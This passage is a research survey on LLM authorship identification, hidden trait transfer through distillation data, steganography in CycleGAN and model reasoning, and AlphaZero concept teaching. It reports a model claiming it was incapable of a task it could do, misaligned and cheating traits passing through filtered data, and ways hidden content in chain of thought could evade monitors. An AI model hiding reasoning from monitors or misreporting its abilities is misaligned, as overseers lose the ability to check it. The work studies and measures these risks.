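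In another experiment, Gemini 4 Argon rewrote the texts to disguise the author's style while trying to keep the content, and Opus 5.5 tried again to identify who wrote them. Its accuracy fell from 35% to 31% on research papers, but from 41% to 16% on a separate set of 398 confidential reviews by six people. The models seem to recognise papers largely by their content and to rely more on style for reviews, though rewriting may also have removed some identifying details. The team did not run this test on the 15,136 ICML reviews, so it is unclear how much of the 55% comes from style.

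It is also unclear how far this signal is imperceptible to people. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) compared people with a language model on the same task, which was to rank five possible authors of a paper from its title and abstract. The model did better, with an effect size (Cliff's δ) of 0.52. This converts easily into an AUC:

AUC = (1 + δ) / 2 = 0.76

So a randomly chosen result from the model beats a randomly chosen human result about 76% of the time. But this task depends mostly on topic, and Desai and colleagues did not test people. One regular reader of Piper's work admitted that they would not have recognised any of her excerpts. A close colleague might do better. A person can learn to recognise a few dozen writers, whereas a model has read many thousands, so people may be limited more by how much they have read than by what they can perceive.

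### The reasons a model gives

Models readily give explanations for their guesses, but these may not show an evaluator what the signal is. Piper found them "absolute nonsense" in many cases. Claude's explanation for one correct answer was that effective altruists, whose movement Piper has written about, famously love the film she had reviewed. For her college essay, ChatGPT's explanation was that the writer was clearly someone who would grow up to explain complex policy. Piper suspects that the models detect slight habits in the prose and then make up a story about how they identified the author.

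The models Desai and colleagues tested gave more sensible reasons. For one signed review in a scientific journal, Fable 5.2 cited the reviewer's description of their own field, a specialist reading of one economic question, and British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. A person who knew the field could follow that reasoning. The team also had a model check 5,414 factual claims in the explanations of ICML reviews against the web, and it judged 96% of them to be supported. However, a model can cite a true fact that had no influence on its answer.

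In another experiment, the team asked models whether a person or an AI had written a document. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models were widespread. The team then took 190 documents that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026. Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on the prose in four cases, the same number as when it judged the unchanged documents twice. The dates it cited therefore had almost no effect on its answers.

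This is the same kind of test as swapping two keys on a keyboard. Nobody has yet systematically tested the clues that models cite when they name a person. Until someone does, a model's explanation is only a suggestion about what to test. It may still help in judging a guess, because Fable 5.2 was right less often when its explanation focused on the form and layout of a review.

### Refusals that hide the ability

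After Anthropic released the next version, Opus 4.8, several people who had repeated Piper's test found that it no longer worked. The model often refused, and sometimes said that it was incapable of the task and that claims about earlier versions were mistaken. When it did guess, it was usually wrong. One writer needed four rounds of persuasion to get any names, and the right one was not among the first 20. Opus 4.7 succeeded with the same request. But that writer had earlier succeeded with Opus 4.8, so the ability had not vanished completely.

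Users disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model to decline to protect privacy, the model had become more cautious about guessing in general, or it had become worse at the task. Some found its wrong guesses suspiciously close to the right answer, but people who already know the answer easily see near misses.

Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2, but not Opus 4.8, on human authors, and their results show how much refusals can distort a measurement. The model gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 through the API. The team then tested the model on 500 comments, chosen to include many by familiar users, using two wordings of the question through both Claude Code and the API. The number of correct names ranged from 22 to 181 across these combinations.

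An evaluator could therefore have reported an accuracy of 4% or 36% for the same model on the same comments. In the worst case, the model refused 443 times, nearly always citing the harm of naming the wrong person. It named someone for only 34 comments but was right about 22 of them, so it could still recognise some writers. Evaluators who count refusals as wrong answers will underestimate such a model, so they need to report refusals separately. A later section discusses whether further training can reveal capabilities hidden by refusals.

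## Traits passed between models through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a language model trained on lists of numbers produced by another model can acquire a trait of that model, such as a preference for owls. They were studying distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use distillation to make cheaper models, and they often filter the teacher's outputs first to keep unwanted behaviour out of the student.

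In the main experiment, the teacher was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with an added instruction that it loved owls. The team had it continue short lists of numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned another copy, the student, without the instruction, on the remaining lists and asked for its favourite animal. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports that the student chose owls more than 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, chose owls 12% of the time. The control accounts for any change that training on lists of numbers might cause by itself, so the remaining difference must come from something the instruction changed in the numbers.

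The team found the same effect for other animals and for trees. It also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) extends the finding to eight more tasks, including summaries of news stories.

Harmful behaviour can also pass to a student. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher (one that behaves in ways its developers did not intend) write out its reasoning on maths problems. They kept only reasoning that led to the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment. A student trained on this reasoning still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, while students of ordinary teachers did not. Number lists had a similar effect even after the team removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals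 in data* (2026).

Not every trait transfers. Cloud and colleagues wrote in forum replies that they had failed to transmit wealth-seeking behaviour. They also wrote that a student model whose teacher loved owls might come to like other birds as well. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found this kind of spillover in five models, mostly between closely related animals, cities or colours.

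One reader who repeated the experiment found that the student also named the owl as its *least* favourite animal about 1% of the time, which the original model almost never did. The training may only have made the word "owl" more likely everywhere. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this possibility in small models. The name of the teacher's animal became much more likely in answers about preferences than in answers to arithmetic or general-knowledge questions, so the students had learned more than to use the word more often.

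### Searching the data for the trait

Cloud and colleagues checked in three ways whether some reference to owls had slipped past the filter. They read many of the examples and saw no sign of the trait. They prompted language models to classify the data by the trait behind it, but the models could not do so reliably. They also tried in-context learning, putting the examples into a model's prompt instead of training the model on them. Models can often pick up a pattern this way, but the examples did not reliably reveal the trait.

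These checks make an overlooked reference unlikely, but the lists may still differ from ordinary ones. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's answers, then made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies, so that their order meant nothing. In Pythia, a family of small research models, students trained on the artificial lists acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as students trained on the real ones. In another family, OLMo, they acquired 5% to 36% as much. Cloud and colleagues had earlier shuffled the numbers across a teacher's answers in GPT-4.1 nano, and the effect mostly disappeared. Order therefore seems to carry more of the signal in some models than in others.

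A person could probably detect the difference in the Pythia data by comparing a tally of thousands of lists with a tally from an ordinary model. Reading the lists one by one would not reveal it, because each list contributes so little. Even the tallies would not show that the difference had anything to do with owls. That connection arises through the student's own weights, the numbers in its network that training adjusts.

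### Why imitation pulls the student toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about students and teachers that start from the same weights. In its simplest form, it takes only a few lines. Let w be the shared starting weights, and suppose that a small amount of training has moved the teacher to w + d. Let f be the outputs that the student will imitate, and J the table of derivatives of those outputs with respect to each weight. For a small d, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about

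f(w + d) − f(w) ≈ J d

Take half the squared length of this difference as the student's error. One small step of gradient descent, which changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, moves the student by

s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The inner product of s and d is positive if the student moves in broadly the same direction as the teacher did, and negative if it moves the opposite way:

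d · s = η dᵀ Jᵀ J d = η ‖J d‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so imitation never moves the student against the teacher's step, whatever the outputs are about. If the teacher's step came from gradient descent on a sentence about loving owls, a small step of imitation will either improve the student's prediction of that sentence or leave it unchanged.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has only two weights. Its liking for owls equals the first weight, and its output on a number task equals the sum of both. Training the teacher to like owls raises the first weight by 0.1, so its number output also rises by 0.1. The student has to match the new number output, but that output doesn't show which weight changed. Gradient descent therefore raises both weights by 0.05. The student now has half the teacher's added liking for owls, although it trained only on the number task.

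The argument fails if the student starts from different weights. Its derivatives then form a different table, K, and its outputs differ from the teacher's by r, which need not equal K d. The inner product becomes η (K d) · r, which can be positive or negative. In the toy example, the student's number output might go down when the first weight goes up, and imitating the teacher would then reduce the student's preference for owls.

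*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for the student's answers instead of its weights. If the student and teacher share a starting point, a single step of imitation either moves the student's answers toward the ones the teacher learned or leaves them unchanged.

#### What the theorem leaves open

The inner product can be zero or too small to have a noticeable effect. One forum reader argued that someone who knew only the theorem would expect the student to move almost at right angles to the teacher's step. A member of Cloud's team replied that ruling out movement in the opposite direction was still informative, but agreed that the theorem alone would not have led them to predict the owl result.

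The theorem also assumes that teacher and student each take a single small step, and that the student imitates the teacher's full scores for every possible output. In the language experiments, training took many steps, and the student was trained only on the numbers the teacher happened to produce, after filtering. The main teacher's trait came from an instruction, which changes no weights, so d is zero and the theorem does not apply directly. Cloud and colleagues also got the same effect from teachers that had acquired their preference through fine-tuning.

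#### Recognising digits without seeing any

An experiment with handwritten digits is closer to the theorem's assumptions. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. Its extra outputs change too, because they depend on the same inner layers. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student never sees a digit or the teacher's digit scores during training, yet Cloud and colleagues found that it could classify digits.

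*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this 100 times with three extra outputs. The students classified an average of 55% of test digits correctly (range 26% to 76%), compared with about 10% for guessing.

Kitkana and Arora also tested whether the theorem's argument holds over many steps. At each step, they compared the direction that improves imitation with the direction that improves digit recognition. The two directions overlapped slightly at 78% of the steps, but on average they were less than half a degree from perpendicular. The researchers then removed any part of each step that helped with digits. The students matched the extra outputs as well as before, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10%. The slight overlap, repeated over many steps, had therefore produced almost all of their ability to recognize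 digits.

### What carries the trait in language models

Language models are much harder to analyse, and researchers have proposed several explanations. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes an early one by Zur and colleagues. A model has to represent many words in limited space, so making "owl" more likely may also make an unrelated number such as 087 more likely, and vice versa. Schrodi and colleagues later found that traits transfer without such pairs. They traced most of the signal to a small share of positions in the lists, where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers.

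Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal state. They also found that the student learns a similar vector. When they cancelled the vector in the teacher but left the instruction in place, the teacher's numbers passed on almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's vector removed more than half of its new preference. They tested 16 animals in one model, and the preference did not transfer for the four animals whose vectors had no effect on the model's stated preference.

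This would explain how meaningless data can carry a trait. Inside the model, the vector represents something like a love of owls, but its effect on lists of numbers is arbitrary and depends on that model's weights. Related animals probably have similar vectors, which would also explain the spillover to other birds.

Hadley and Gultepe found further evidence that the link between a trait and the numbers is accidental. When they gave teacher and student the same random changes to their weights, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. If the teacher were using real associations, such as writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, the changes should have blurred those associations and weakened the effect. The researchers also found that students did not learn a steering vector when the teacher's trait came from an instruction, which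 contradicts Blank and colleagues. The two groups ran their main tests on different models, which may partly explain the disagreement.

#### Is the effect an artefact?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and limits how the weights can change. A setting called the rank determines how strict the limit is. They found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none with ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely.

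Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that this pattern came from using the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank. When they chose the best rate for each rank, stricter limits gave stronger transfer. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, the most restricted student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with ordinary fine-tuning. But LoRA is not necessary for transfer. Feng's earlier post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, reports that ordinary fine-tuning also transmitted the trait when the training data grew to as many as a million lists.

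Feng and colleagues suspect that any limit on training favours simple changes to the model. Acquiring a preference for cats may be a simpler way to match the teacher's numbers than making many separate adjustments to how the model continues lists.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on the wording around a question. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the standard introduction used in training, but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% for the original model. An evaluator who left out that introduction would have seen hardly any effect.

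### From preferences to skills

A reader of Cloud's forum post asked whether a student could learn to recite a made-up constant hundreds of digits long. The reader guessed that it could not, because imitation might strengthen tendencies a model already has but not teach new ones. Cloud's team also expected that a student would fail to learn long passwords.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested another kind of new skill. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a task that no model could have been trained on before. They then trained a student on unrelated text from the teacher, after removing all digits and any words connected with the task. The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula. The student had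 therefore learned something new, though not much more than the formula captures. This happened only when the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words. A student trained only on the words the teacher chose learned the format of the answers but failed to predict them.

Strengthening an existing skill was easier. A teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions, and training students on those answers raised their letter-counting accuracy from 27% to between 44% and 60%, depending on the type of fine-tuning. A control student stayed at 27%. In another test, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

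Dubiński and colleagues also looked for a steering vector that would reproduce the two skills. The best vector for the prediction task matched the student on familiar inputs but did much worse on slightly different ones. A single vector may explain a preference for owls, but one does not seem to explain everything students can acquire.

### Models with different starting weights

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not transmit traits to Qwen2.5, a model from another company. Transfer also failed between GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions. It worked between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model. The abstract of the 2026 journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, limits the effect to models with "the same (or behaviourally matched)" starting points. Dubiński and colleagues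 saw the same limit with letter counting. A student model from another family scored 9.5%, close to its control's 9.3%, although the same model reached 81% when they trained it on the task directly.

In early reports of transfer between model families, traits passed through ordinary prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that favourable attitudes, for example toward the United Kingdom, passed from one company's model to others through text from which filters had removed every mention of the subject. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that people and language models could often spot faint hints of the attitude by reading such text. The transfer probably depended on meaning that survived the filter, so it is weak evidence against the need for shared weights.

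Tang and colleagues provide better evidence because their students trained only on numbers. They ran thousands of experiments with small models and counted how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
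| Pythia, same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row shows far more successes than chance would produce, so shared starting weights are not strictly necessary. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only models that share them. But the typical gain falls from 35 points within one Pythia model to less than one point when both the weights and the order of the text differ. The table also leaves out students that did not beat every control, so the average gain across all students is even smaller. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the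 student's general command of language.

Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer when students imitated the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But these probabilities can expose the trait directly, since the teacher may give "bear" a high probability even in a text that never mentions animals. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely words, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one once the team removed animal names from the comparison.

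### Consequences for distillation

A developer who filters a teacher model's outputs may still pass on its faults, especially if the student comes from the same original model. Companies often train new models on the outputs of their earlier ones. Oskar Hollinsworth of the safety research group FAR.AI, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that such accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. It is not clear how often these accidents happen. Dubiński and colleagues point out that commercial training data is larger and more varied than theirs and may overlap in meaning with the trait, which could make transfer stronger, but they did not test this.

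Newer methods can detect some of what the first checks missed. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a method that identifies hidden traits without needing them specified in advance and prevents the student from acquiring them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) recovers a written prompt that reflects the trait, even from some data that affects models other than the teacher.

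In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) could identify the trait of nearly every student from its weights. When they used a student to interpret the text prompts for an image generator, the generator drew that student's favourite animal more often. Training on the numbers had changed how the student represented the animal, not only what it wrote about it.

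Even asking the student directly can miss a trait it already has. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of "cat" as the favourite animal rose steadily from the start of training, but for about a thousand steps the student almost never gave that answer. The usual way of generating text excludes unlikely words, so "cat" could not appear until its probability was high enough.

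## Information hidden in the images and text that models produce

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) described a system that restored details of an aerial photograph from a map that did not visibly contain them. CycleGAN, which Zhu and colleagues had introduced the same year, translates images from one style to another. Chu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, and it learned to turn a photograph into a map and the map back into a photograph. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The map showed that area as solid grey, yet the restored photograph had the dots in the same places.

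A network that has seen many roofs could invent a plausible pattern, but it could not guess this exact one. It also could not have memorised the photograph, which was not in its training data. The network made the second photograph from the map alone, so the map must have contained the dots in some form that people did not notice. The researchers found the same thing with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other kinds of image. Hiding information inside something that looks ordinary is called steganography.

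### Why training rewarded a hidden signal

A CycleGAN has two translators, here F from photographs to maps and G from maps to photographs. Nobody gives it matching pairs, so training can't compare a map with the correct one. It relies on two other requirements. The first is that each translated image must look realistic to a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. The second is that a round trip must return the original photograph x, so training reduces the error

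‖G(F(x)) − x‖

which adds up the differences in brightness over all the pixels. The designers hoped that this would force the map to show roads and buildings where the photograph had them.

But many photographs share one correct map, because a map leaves out the colour of roofs and the position of most trees. Suppose that half of all roofs are black (brightness 0) and half are white (brightness 1), and that the map shows both as the same grey. Whatever brightness c between 0 and 1 the second translator chooses, its average error is

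½ c + ½ (1 − c) = ½

If the two greys differ very slightly, the second translator can learn to tell them apart and the error can fall to zero. The discriminator will accept the map as long as the difference is too faint for it to detect. Training therefore rewards a faint signal, which the first translator learns to produce while the second learns to respond to it.

The discriminator is also poorly suited to detecting this. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) points out that the discriminator is never given a real and a generated image of the same place, so it has to learn what maps look like in general.

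Newspapers described the result as deceit. UnHerd (2019) quotes a headline about a "clever AI" that hid data from its creator to cheat. Chu and colleagues also use the word "cheat", in quotation marks, but their results can be explained without an intention to deceive. The designers wanted the visible map to carry the information, but the training goal didn't specify that.

### How the researchers confirmed it

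Chu and colleagues first enhanced the contrast around each pixel. This revealed a fine pattern in areas of the generated maps that had looked solid. A real map treated the same way did not show the pattern.

The pattern might still be a harmless by-product, so they tested whether the second translator used it. They added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much the restored photographs changed. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to see, changed the photographs almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied over distances of two pixels or more, had little effect. Most of the information was therefore in the fine pattern rather than in the broad shapes that people see as the map.

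These results could also mean that the translator is fragile. In the most direct test, the researchers edited a tree onto a field in the photograph, in two places, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the photograph restored from it contained both trees. Adding one of the changes to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree, so the pattern was not a general code for trees.

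They could also make the second translator produce almost any photograph they chose by slightly altering almost any map. The alteration needed became smaller as training went on, which suggests that the second translator was becoming more sensitive to faint signals.

Bashkirova and colleagues found the same behaviour in two other translation systems, one of which they had modified to include the round-trip requirement. In one example, CycleGAN translated a street scene from a video game into a map of labelled objects. It wrongly labelled a car as part building and part tree, but the car reappeared in the restored scene.

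Two changes to the training each reduced the translation error by about 30% on a task that turned pictures of one computer-generated actor into pictures of another. One added noise to the translated image before it was translated back, to destroy any faint signal in it. The other added a second discriminator, which received the original and restored images together and was trained to identify the restored one. Both changes also made the system less sensitive to noise, which is unsurprising for a system trained with noise.

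A better check was to replace every colour in the object map with the nearest colour found in real object maps, which removes faint variations. In this test, the system with the second discriminator relied more on the visible map than the original CycleGAN did, but still seemed to hide information about road markings. *StegoGAN* (2024) uses this tendency to hide information to keep invented features out of translated images.

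### Comparing a message with innocent ones

Chu and colleagues had real maps to compare with the generated ones. Classical theory assumes that such a comparison is possible. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin (2000) treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses: either a message comes from the distribution C of innocent messages, or it comes from the distribution S of messages with hidden content. The measure of security is the relative entropy between the two:

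D = Σ C(m) log₂ [C(m) / S(m)]

where the sum runs over all possible messages m. For example, suppose that only two messages are possible. Innocent senders use each half the time, while senders with something to hide use the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. D is then about 0.03 bits. An observer who sees one message, equally likely to come from either kind of sender, can do no better than to suspect the first message and trust the second, which is right 55% of the time. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and no inspection of the messages can beat guessing, however much they convey to the intended reader.

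This definition is hard to apply to a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers and evaluators read this text to check what a model is doing, so hidden content in it would matter. But Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that there is no known distribution of innocent reasoning. Collecting innocent examples would require already knowing which ones hide nothing, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. Ordinary reasoning also varies a lot between models.

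Evaluators often look for strange or illegible text as a sign of hidden information. But odd wording may be a harmless leftover from training, and text with hidden content may look entirely normal.

### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose to measure what a text enables its readers to do. They compare a Receiver, which may be able to decode hidden content, with a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. When the question is whether a model hides things in its own reasoning, the model that wrote the text is also the Receiver. An auditor chooses a task with known answers and a way of scoring it, such as accuracy. Let U be the best average score that a reader can achieve. The usable information in the text is the gain from reading it:

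I = U(with the text) − U(without the text)

The steganographic gap is the Receiver's gain minus the Sentinel's. Dividing it by the Receiver's gain, if that is positive, gives a normalised gap:

gap = (I_receiver − I_sentinel) / I_receiver = 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver

A text counts as steganographic if the gap is positive. In one experiment, reading the text raised the Receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the Sentinel's by 37. The difference is 15 points, and the normalised gap is 1 − 37/52, or about 0.29, which means the Sentinel's gain was 29% smaller than the Receiver's.

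This definition covers the classical one. In the example with two messages, suppose the task is to identify which kind of sender wrote a message. The Receiver knows the code and, by assumption, always recognises a message with hidden content, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. The Sentinel's accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, which gives a gap of 1 − 5/50 = 0.9. If the Sentinel could not tell messages with hidden content from innocent ones, the gap would be 1.

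#### Experiments with known codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on texts in which they had hidden information themselves, so they knew what result to expect. First, they disguised a growing share of the words in the Sentinel's copy of the reasoning. When the same model filled both roles, the gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1.

They then trained models to track a series of coin flips and taught some of the models private code words. The gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel had learned no code words and close to zero when the Sentinel and Receiver were the same model. The 0.29 above comes from a Sentinel that knew all but two of the Receiver's code words. In another pair, the Sentinel also lacked two code words but the gap was 0.70, so the number of missing words alone does not predict the gap. The gap may have been larger because that Sentinel had never been trained to use code words.

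The 52-point gain in this experiment is slightly larger than the definition allows. A coin has two sides, so a reader that always gives the more common answer is right at least half the time, and the text can add at most 50 points. The team estimated the best possible scores by prompting the models to answer immediately. The models must have scored below 50% without the text, so prompting did not always find the best possible score.

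The gap also depended on the task. For one set of partly disguised texts, the gap was near zero when readers had to solve the problem, because the information they needed was still legible. The gap was large when they had to notice whether the text included a remark about being evaluated, so an auditor who tested only problem-solving would have missed the gap.

When the Sentinel had more time to reason, it worked out the code words more often and the gap shrank. The team also trained a model to rewrite the texts so that the gap would shrink without changing the Receiver's answers. The rewriting nearly closed the gap, mostly by making the information available to the Sentinel.

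In the last experiment, a model learned to summarize loan applications in a tone that indicated the decision. An untrained copy also predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time, so the gap was not positive. The information was implicit, but any capable reader could use it, so the definition rightly does not count it as hidden.

#### What the gap can miss

The gap can be positive even when nobody has hidden anything, because a Sentinel that is worse at the subject may get less from an open text. A weak Sentinel can also make the gap too small. In the first experiment, a smaller model sometimes gained more from a lightly disguised text than the Receiver did, because it had performed worse without the text. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several Sentinels of different abilities. Newer Sentinels are not always better. In one test, Sentinels from the Receiver's own model family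 seemed to extract more from its disguised reasoning than Sentinels from a newer family did, perhaps because their training was similar to the Receiver's.

A gap of zero is also limited evidence, because it covers only the tasks that the auditor chose. Anwar and colleagues proved that for any finite list of tasks, there is a text with a gap of zero on all of them and a positive gap on some other task. The hidden information only has to be irrelevant to every task on the list. For instance, an invisible identifier that a company adds to its model's text does not help anyone solve maths problems, so a test based on maths problems will not detect it.

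The measure is most sensitive to information that affects decisions. A single hidden yes or no can produce a large gap if the task depends on it, even though comparing distributions might take many messages to detect it.

### Hidden reasoning in current models

Tests in 2025 and 2026, including *NEST*, which covered 34 models, found that the frontier models of the time could hide short pieces of information in text but could not reliably work through a problem while hiding the reasoning.

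Anthropic tests whether models hide information in the wording of their reasoning without being asked. Another model rewrites the reasoning in different words, and Anthropic then retrains a model on either the originals or the rewritten versions. If the exact wording carried useful hidden information, a model retrained on the rewritten versions should perform worse. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that models retrained on either version solved about 86% of maths problems, compared with 16% after retraining on empty reasoning.

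The result suggests that most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. Anwar and colleagues object that rewriting may leave a hidden signal in place, which would also make the original and rewritten text equally useful. A difference in usefulness would be ambiguous too, because rewriting can damage the ordinary meaning. In their tests on loan summaries, thorough rewriting changed or lost relevant facts in 16% of cases. One rewritten summary presented a year's expenses as a month's, making the applicant's expenses look twelve times as high.

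## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Nothing in a chess position is hidden from the players, but even a very strong player can miss the best move because they lack the idea behind it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without learning from human games. If it learned ideas that people never had, researchers might be able to find them in its neural network and teach them to people.

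Researchers first looked for ideas that people already had. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that the network's internal state encodes many human chess concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers, which carry out the first steps of the computation, encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, compared with only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers. The team describes the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations", but these layers may just have dropped information no longer needed to choose a move. A poor probe result also doesn't prove that the information is absent, as a later section explains.

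In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They released a first version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023.

### Separating chosen lines from rejected ones

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal state. The direction is a list of weights, one for each number in a layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a position's score on that concept.

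Nobody had labels for unknown concepts, so the team used AlphaZero's own choices. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible moves and replies, then picks one line of play over the others. If there is a reason for the plan, something should be more present along the chosen line than along a rejected one. The team therefore looked for the smallest weights v that satisfy

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

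where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the internal states after t moves of the chosen and the rejected line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping this sum small sets most weights to zero, which strips out irrelevant information. A list of zeros also satisfies the conditions as printed, so in practice the method needs a further requirement, such as a minimum gap between the two lines.

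Suppose a layer has only three numbers. Subtracting the rejected line's numbers from the chosen line's gives 0, 2 and −3 at the first step, and 1, 2 and 1 at the second. Only the second number is higher in the chosen line both times. If the weighted gap must be at least 1 at each step, the smallest solution gives that number a weight of ½ and the others zero. Each of the two AlphaZero layers that the team searched has 16,384 numbers.

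Because a single comparison could easily produce a direction that fits only by chance, the team compared each chosen line with several rejected lines that branched off at different moves, and ignored pairs that AlphaZero rated about equally. For plans that work by preventing something, the team reversed the inequality.

### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many of the directions found this way correspond to ideas people already know, or apply to only one position. To find more advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, differed by 75, so the stronger version should score about 61% of the points in games between them.

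Next they tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

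The students learned much more from the concept positions than from random ones. After 50 passes through a small set, they did as well on the test positions as AlphaZero had done after another 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. But training on the concept positions also improved their choices in random positions more than training on random positions did, so some of the benefit may have come from generally instructive examples rather than from one particular concept.

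This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. The team then checked whether the rest were new relative to human games. They ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted a set of basic directions from each. For every concept, they measured how well each set could reconstruct it:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

Each error is the squared distance between the concept and its best reconstruction. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many basic directions the reconstruction used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 out of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

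The internal states from AlphaZero's games spanned only about 5% more directions than those from human games in one of the two layers (8,269 against 7,857) and 3% more in the other. A high novelty score does not prove that no person has had the idea, because grandmasters may know a manoeuvre but avoid the positions in which it works.

### The study with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had won a world championship title. Each player received three or four concepts that no other player received, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In each puzzle, the player had to find the best continuation from a given position, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

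In the first phase, the players solved puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The team divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random. It gave the players no explanations and never told them which puzzles shared a concept, so they had to work out any common idea from the examples.

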